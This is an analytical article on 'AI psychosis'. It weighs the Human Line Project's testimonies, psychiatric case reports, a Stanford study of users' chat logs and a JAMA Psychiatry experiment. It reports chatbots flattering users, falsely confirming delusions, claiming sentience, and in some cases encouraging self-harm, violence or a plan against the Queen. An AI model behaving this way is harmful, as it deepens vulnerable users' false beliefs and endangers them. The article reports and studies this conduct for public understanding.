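Patriquin calls the project's cases "a small sample" of the hundreds of thousands of people in OpenAI's data, and a snapshot of a far larger crisis. He can safely say "larger", since many episodes must have gone unreported, but "sample" is harder to defend. OpenAI counted users who showed possible signs of illness, whatever the cause, while the project collects accounts from people who blame a chatbot for harm. Nobody knows how far the two groups overlap. The project's cases can show what some episodes look like, but not how many of OpenAI's 560,000 users had similar experiences.

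Few critics have made the sampling objection against the project by name. Mills Rodrigo does so in half a sentence of a sympathetic article. Stephen also names the project, but his complaint is that a nonprofit cannot match the AI companies' money, and he accepts the project's numbers without question. Alexander has doubts about "high-profile anecdotes" in general but does not mention the project.

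Brisson does not directly answer the point about self-selection in any of his interviews with these outlets. He defends collecting testimony on the grounds that somebody had to begin. He told The Hustle that policymakers "didn't have proper research" and that he wanted a proof of concept. He made a similar case to the Commons committee. In the official transcript, House of Commons' *Evidence* (2026), he described existing research as resting on hypothesis and said "we have the data right now". He asked for funding and mentioned work with Princeton and Stanford, "but none has been researched so far". The Stanford-led study of chat logs came out within months.

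The testimonies are good evidence that Brisson's relative was not a freak case. A few dozen similar accounts from strangers were enough to justify a proper investigation, even without a base rate. Drug regulators similarly collect voluntary reports of side effects and treat a cluster as a reason to look further. Brisson made the comparison with drugs himself when he asked the committee what anyone would do about a drug with 80 hospitalizations. But a regulator would next ask how many people had taken the drug and how many of them would have gone to hospital anyway.

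His answer fails when he uses the cases to suggest scale. In the same opening statement, he cited "300 cases of psychosis" alongside OpenAI's figures, which he gave as 540,000 people a week discussing psychotic ideas and 2.5 million discussing suicidal ideation. The first figure is close to the usual 560,000, but he left out the qualifier "possible signs". The second is about twice the 1.2 million implied by OpenAI's 0.15% figure for suicidal planning or intent. He may have added the separate 0.15% for emotional reliance on ChatGPT. He also told the committee that "this can happen to anyone", a claim about the whole population's risk that no collection of cases can support.

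Working with universities helps with some of this, because the Stanford-led team could study what users and chatbots wrote in far more detail than a questionnaire allows. But the logs came from 19 people who reported harm, so the selection problem remains. The AI companies have much of the data a better study would need, and Brisson cannot make them share it. Eric Lin, a Stanford psychiatrist who testified in favor of Washington State's chatbot disclosure law, told Mills Rodrigo that he wished for "more data transparency from the big model companies".

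## Whether chatbots caused the crises, and the charge of moral panic

Even complete data from the AI companies would not show what would have happened to each person in the project's files without the chatbot. Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that anyone judging these products should keep asking "Compared to what?" Press reports often did not distinguish between four different answers.

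| Claim about the chatbot | What would have happened without it |
|---|---|
| It started the psychosis | The person would have stayed well |
| It worsened an existing illness | The person would have been ill, but less severely |
| It supplied the content of the delusion | The person would have been just as ill, with a different false belief |
| The person used it heavily because they were already unwell | The person would have been just as ill, and the long chats were a symptom |

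John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who treats psychosis, has published a similar scheme with two others, which he explains in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* (2026). In this scheme, a chatbot can be the catalyst of a psychosis, the amplifier of an existing one or the object of a delusion. It can also be a "co-author", whose replies build a story that pushes the user toward a risky act. His example is the British teenager who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the Queen, after a chatbot's replies encouraged the plan.

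These roles leave out the possibility that illness came first and led to the chatbot use. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, a 2026 paper on mechanisms and clinical risks, calls it "equally plausible" that existing vulnerability leads to intensive use, which then makes the illness worse. One person's crisis can therefore fit several rows of the table at different times.

### The claims applied to reported cases

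Alexander Taylor, a 35-year-old Florida man, had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder and schizophrenia before his crisis. The Independent reports that he became obsessed with Juliet, a character he had created with ChatGPT, and came to believe that OpenAI had killed her. He attacked a relative who tried to reason with him, then charged at police with a knife, and they shot him dead. ChatGPT did not start his schizophrenia. It may have worsened the illness or only supplied the subject of his delusions, but the subject mattered, because a man who thinks a company has murdered someone he loves has a reason to be violent.

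Drugs complicate other cases. The title of one clinical report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, attributes the start of the illness to a substance and only the corroboration of the delusions to the chatbot. A news story that left out the substance would make this look like a simple case of AI psychosis.

Brooks's case is harder to classify, even though his chats are well documented. The psychiatrist Nina Vasan reviewed them for The New York Times and saw signs of mania with psychotic features, pointing to the long hours, the missed meals and sleep, and his grandiose ideas about his inventions. She also considered his cannabis use significant, because cannabis can cause psychosis. Brooks disagreed, saying he had smoked for decades without psychological trouble.

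Brooks's therapist, who did not think he was psychotic, had different evidence from Vasan. Vasan had a record of what Brooks wrote in May, during the episode. The therapist could talk to Brooks, but only from July, more than a month after he had stopped believing in the theory, and a manic episode could have passed by then.

Brooks's belief doesn't look much like a textbook delusion, which persists despite contrary evidence. He kept asking for contrary evidence, but ChatGPT's replies falsely confirmed his theory. When Gemini's reply finally contradicted the theory, he challenged ChatGPT and gave the theory up. His best friend and several others had been drawn in too, and nobody has suggested that they were all psychotic. Moderators of the project's support group told Futurism that they had pulled several other users back from the edge of a breakdown, which would be surprising if those users'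 beliefs were fixed.

If the therapist was right, ChatGPT did much to mislead a healthy man, and "psychosis" is the wrong word for what happened to him. If Vasan was right, the word fits better, but mania, cannabis and lack of sleep could instead explain how it began. Vasan's description of the chatbot as an accelerant that turned a "little spark" into "a full-blown fire" implies that it worsened the episode but leaves open what started it.

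### Patients whom psychiatrists examined

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, San Francisco, is the most detailed clinical account. It describes a 26-year-old medical professional, called Ms. A, who took medication for depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, including a stimulant, but had never been psychotic or manic. After being on call left her 36 hours short of sleep, she began using GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. She spent another sleepless night trying to find out whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself.

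ChatGPT's output included warnings that it could never replace him. She pressed on, encouraging it to use "magical realism energy". Its replies described "digital resurrection tools" and included the lines "You’re not crazy. You’re not stuck. You’re at the edge of something." Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that ChatGPT was testing her. Her delusions cleared with antipsychotic medication, and she went home after seven days.

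She relapsed three months later. By then her outpatient psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, she had gone back to long ChatGPT sessions, and she had lost sleep because of air travel. The delusion about her brother returned, although she had moved to GPT-5 and found it "much harder to manipulate". Pierre and colleagues concede that this second episode arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT, which supports the view that the chatbot's role was coincidental. But they conclude from the first set of chat logs that ChatGPT "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role".

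Ms. A's psychosis was new-onset, meaning she had never had an episode before, but she had several risk factors besides the chatbot. Pierre and colleagues suspect that similar factors were present in many of the cases reported in the media and went unnoticed because nobody took a careful history. Paul Appelbaum, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, told Live Science that it may be hard to tell in an individual case whether a chatbot triggered an episode or amplified one that was already emerging.

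The 12 patients whom Keith Sakata described to CNN are better evidence than press interviews, since he examined each of them. But he said that chatbots had partly made their psychosis worse, not that they had caused it. Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they’re probably making it worse*, a commentary that draws on an interview with him, takes the same view in its headline. Without similar patients who had not used chatbots, Sakata's 12 can't show how much difference the chatbots made.

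Torous, in Boston, had the opposite experience. After reading the news he expected a wave of patients, but it never came. He is comfortable saying that AI as a catalyst is "very rare", partly because people are not arriving at hospital saying that AI caused their illness. The lack of such reports is weak evidence, because someone who believes a chatbot has come alive is unlikely to blame it, and a doctor who doesn't ask about chatbots may never hear of it. His impression is stronger evidence against a very large effect, since emergency departments would probably notice if first episodes among users had doubled.

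### Nineteen people's chat logs

The Stanford-led study by Moore and colleagues, which covers 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, is the largest analysis of what such users and their chatbots wrote to each other. The researchers recruited participants through a survey open from September 2025 to January 2026, which they advertised publicly, on a private social media site and by word of mouth. The Human Line Project passed on further logs after removing identifying details, and journalists referred some participants whose stories they had already investigated. The researchers thank Brisson and Brooks in the acknowledgments.

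The team wrote 28 codes for kinds of message, such as a user expressing a delusional belief or a chatbot claiming to be sentient. One of Google's Gemini models then applied the codes, because no team could read so much text. Among the results:

- 15.5% of users' messages showed delusional thinking.
- 21.2% of chatbot messages misrepresented the chatbot as sentient.
- 37.5% of chatbot messages ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas.
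- After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages.
- Users expressed suicidal or self-harming thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%.

Chatbots also encouraged violent thoughts in a third of the cases where users voiced them. (One passage in the paper gives 17%, apparently a mix-up with the share of cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence.) One of the 19 participants died by suicide.

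The most quoted result, that more than 70% of chatbot messages were sycophantic, needs some care. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user, but the researchers also counted summarizing what the user had just said to show understanding, as a good therapist does. Such summaries accounted for 36.3% of chatbot messages. The automated coding matched the human majority 77.9% of the time overall, but agreement on whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities was barely better than chance.

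The study's design limits what can be concluded about cause. The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion, so it is no surprise that all 19 participants seemed delusional. They had no diagnoses of the participants and no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message, but a user who was already infatuated would both write such messages and keep talking. Moore was cautious in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), saying that chatbots appear to encourage the spirals, or at least contribute to them.

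The research involved interests both for and against OpenAI. The project that supplied the logs had sent plaintiffs to the lawyers suing OpenAI, while OpenAI gave the researchers a gift and credits for using its models. Neither tie is hidden, and the results are unfavorable to OpenAI.

### Experiments on chatbots and theories about people

An experiment in *JAMA Psychiatry* had a control condition, which the chat logs lacked. For *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, Shen and colleagues (2026) wrote 79 prompts containing psychotic symptoms, such as suspicion or grandiosity. They paired each with an ordinary prompt of similar length and language, according to Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026). On 28 and 29 August 2025, the researchers gave all 158 prompts to three versions of ChatGPT. Clinicians rated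 each of the 474 replies as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate, without knowing which version had written it.

Psychotic prompts drew worse replies from every version of ChatGPT tested. NEI's *This Month in Psychopharmacology* gives odds ratios of 43 for the free version, 14 for GPT-4o and 9 for GPT-5 Auto. An analysis of all the versions together put the free version's odds ratio at about 26, which is why both 43 and 26 appear in the press.

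Psychiatric News wrote that GPT-5 Auto gave less appropriate replies at "nine times the rate", but the figure is an odds ratio, and the difference in rates is smaller. If, hypothetically, 5% of replies to ordinary prompts fell short, an odds ratio of 9 would mean that about 32% of replies to psychotic prompts did, which is between six and seven times the rate. An odds ratio of 43 would mean about 70%. These would still be bad results for a product that anyone can use without an account.

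Amandeep Jutla, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that they found no statistical difference between GPT-4o and the supposedly safer GPT-5. 404 Media reported that a later test, using 116-turn conversations, did find differences between models. GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini carried the highest risk when a simulated user claimed to be living in a computer simulation, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 responded more safely. But neither experiment involved human users. Both measured how a chatbot responds to someone who already seems delusional, so they can't show whether that person would have been well without it.

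Researchers have tried to fill this gap with theories about the mechanism. In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) propose an "amplification spiral" in which the chatbot mirrors the user's wording, elaborates the user's ideas into new personalized material, and validates them without checking them against reality. They attribute the phrase to people with lived experience, citing a page on the Human Line Project's website. They also cite a 47-year-old man with no earlier illness and 300 hours of chats, who can only be Brooks, as a case of AI-associated delusions. The paper does not include his therapist's view. Some of the apparent academic confirmation of the project's account therefore comes from the project itself and the press.

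In their review, Augustin and colleagues write that "no reported case has established a causal relationship" and call the spiral they describe a hypothesis. Harrison Dupré's (2026) Futurism article about the review was nevertheless headlined *New Paper Proposes What Really Causes AI Psychosis*.

Other work has similar limits. Dohnány and colleagues described a feedback loop between chatbot flattery and human bias, and tested it in simulations. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on AI psychosis, six of them conceptual and one based on simulated users. The human experiments closest to the causal question, which Augustin and colleagues call preliminary, suggest that sycophantic replies make people more certain of what they already believe. Greater certainty is a plausible step toward delusion, but it is far from psychosis.

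On this evidence, the claim that chatbots worsened the crises is the best supported of the four. Chatbots demonstrably validate users in ways that psychiatrists would expect to do harm, and Sakata's patients and Ms. A's first episode fit that expectation. Nobody has yet shown that a chatbot caused psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, although it may have happened.

### Brisson's explanation

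Brisson has blamed the crises partly on ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats. He told Patriquin that chatbots, like cults, cut users off from their families by convincing them of their own genius or righteousness. He also pointed to loneliness and to a shortage of therapy, which leaves suffering people turning to a chatbot as the easiest solution.

It is reasonable to suspect that chatbot memory contributed to the crises. The former OpenAI board member Helen Toner made the same point about Brooks's chats, and The New York Times thought that reports of delusional conversations had increased around the time OpenAI released its new memory feature. The Times dates that release to February 2025, but Harrison Dupré writes in *Was This the Moment That AI Psychosis Began?* that OpenAI's chief executive announced it on 10 April, when Brisson's relative had already been in hospital for weeks. If the later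 date is right, the new feature can't explain the episode that led to the project, though an older and more limited form of memory might have contributed.

The comparison with cults has some academic support. Augustin and colleagues suggest that when a previously healthy person develops such beliefs, conspiracy theories and cults may be better models than schizophrenia. This supports Brisson's argument about influence but weakens the case for calling the result psychosis. Isolation is more ambiguous evidence. Within a week of announcing his sentient AI, Brisson's relative had cut off everyone in the family except Brisson, and when police reached him he seemed not to have eaten or slept for days. The chatbot may have encouraged all of this, but withdrawal and sleeplessness can also be early signs of a psychotic or manic episode.

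Brisson's explanations about loneliness and scarce therapy fit less well with the rest of what he says. Both describe problems that started before the person used the chatbot, which makes the fourth claim in the table more plausible. Also, by his own figure, only about 5% of the conversations that ended in delusion began with someone looking for therapy.

Brisson has said little on record about people who were already ill. His relative had no history of mental illness, and in his statement to the Commons committee he treated everyone as at risk. Vasan agrees that "no one is free from risk here", but says some people are more likely than others to develop delusions. Stevie Chancellor, a computer scientist who worked on the Stanford-led study, said in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* that AI can "spark the downward spiral" but does not create the biological conditions that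 make someone prone to delusions. Brisson could accept that and still argue that the companies' products harm vulnerable people.

### Is the alarm a moral panic?

A moral panic is public alarm out of proportion to the evidence for a supposed threat. Stanley Cohen made the term famous in 1972 with a study of the British reaction to fights between two youth groups, the mods and the rockers. In 1994 the sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda set out five criteria: concern, hostility toward those held responsible, consensus that the threat is real, disproportion, and volatility, meaning the alarm flares up and dies down suddenly.

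The venture capitalist David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, made the charge of moral panic on the All-In podcast. According to Gizmodo, he called "bullshit on the whole concept" and likened it to the fears about social media 20 years earlier. His co-host Chamath Palihapitiya blamed loneliness, as Brisson does. The American Spectator's *A New Psychosis Consuming America* also calls the alarm a panic, arguing that cult literature or political pamphlets could play the same part as ChatGPT: "The props change. The illness does not." But it accepts that chatbots can magnify existing struggles and that the risks to children are profound.

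People have long built delusions around new technology. Moore and colleagues cite a 1919 description of patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them. Pierre and colleagues write that if chatbots are only the latest such theme, the recent coverage could be a manifestation of moral panic, but they also describe AI-associated psychosis as a "novel public health risk". Torous is sceptical of the press reports but sees a difference from older technology, because a psychiatrist can convincingly tell a patient that the television is not talking to them, whereas "AI really does talk to you".

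Concern is evident from the lawsuits and the parliamentary hearing. In December 2025, 42 US state attorneys general also wrote to chatbot developers demanding safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". There is hostility too, but reporters have mostly directed it at some of the richest companies in the world and treated spiralers with sympathy, whereas the panics Cohen described were directed at groups of young people whom the public saw as deviant. Consensus is partial at best, because Sacks, Torous and Brisson disagree about whether there is much of a problem. The coverage grew quickly in the summer of 2025 but was still going a year later, so it has not been especially volatile.

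The remaining question, whether the alarm is disproportionate, matters most and can't be settled without knowing how often chatbots cause these episodes. Sacks would need that figure to show that the alarm is excessive, as would Brisson to show that it is justified. Sacks's comparison with social media doesn't help much, because researchers still disagree about how much harm social media did.

Individual statements can still be disproportionate. Examples are Brisson's "300 cases of psychosis", The Observer's "psychiatric emergencies" and the CBC's title about Brooks. Correcting them would make the coverage more accurate, but it would not show how large the underlying problem is.

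Brisson has not publicly answered the charge of moral panic or said what finding would persuade him that the danger was smaller than he thought.
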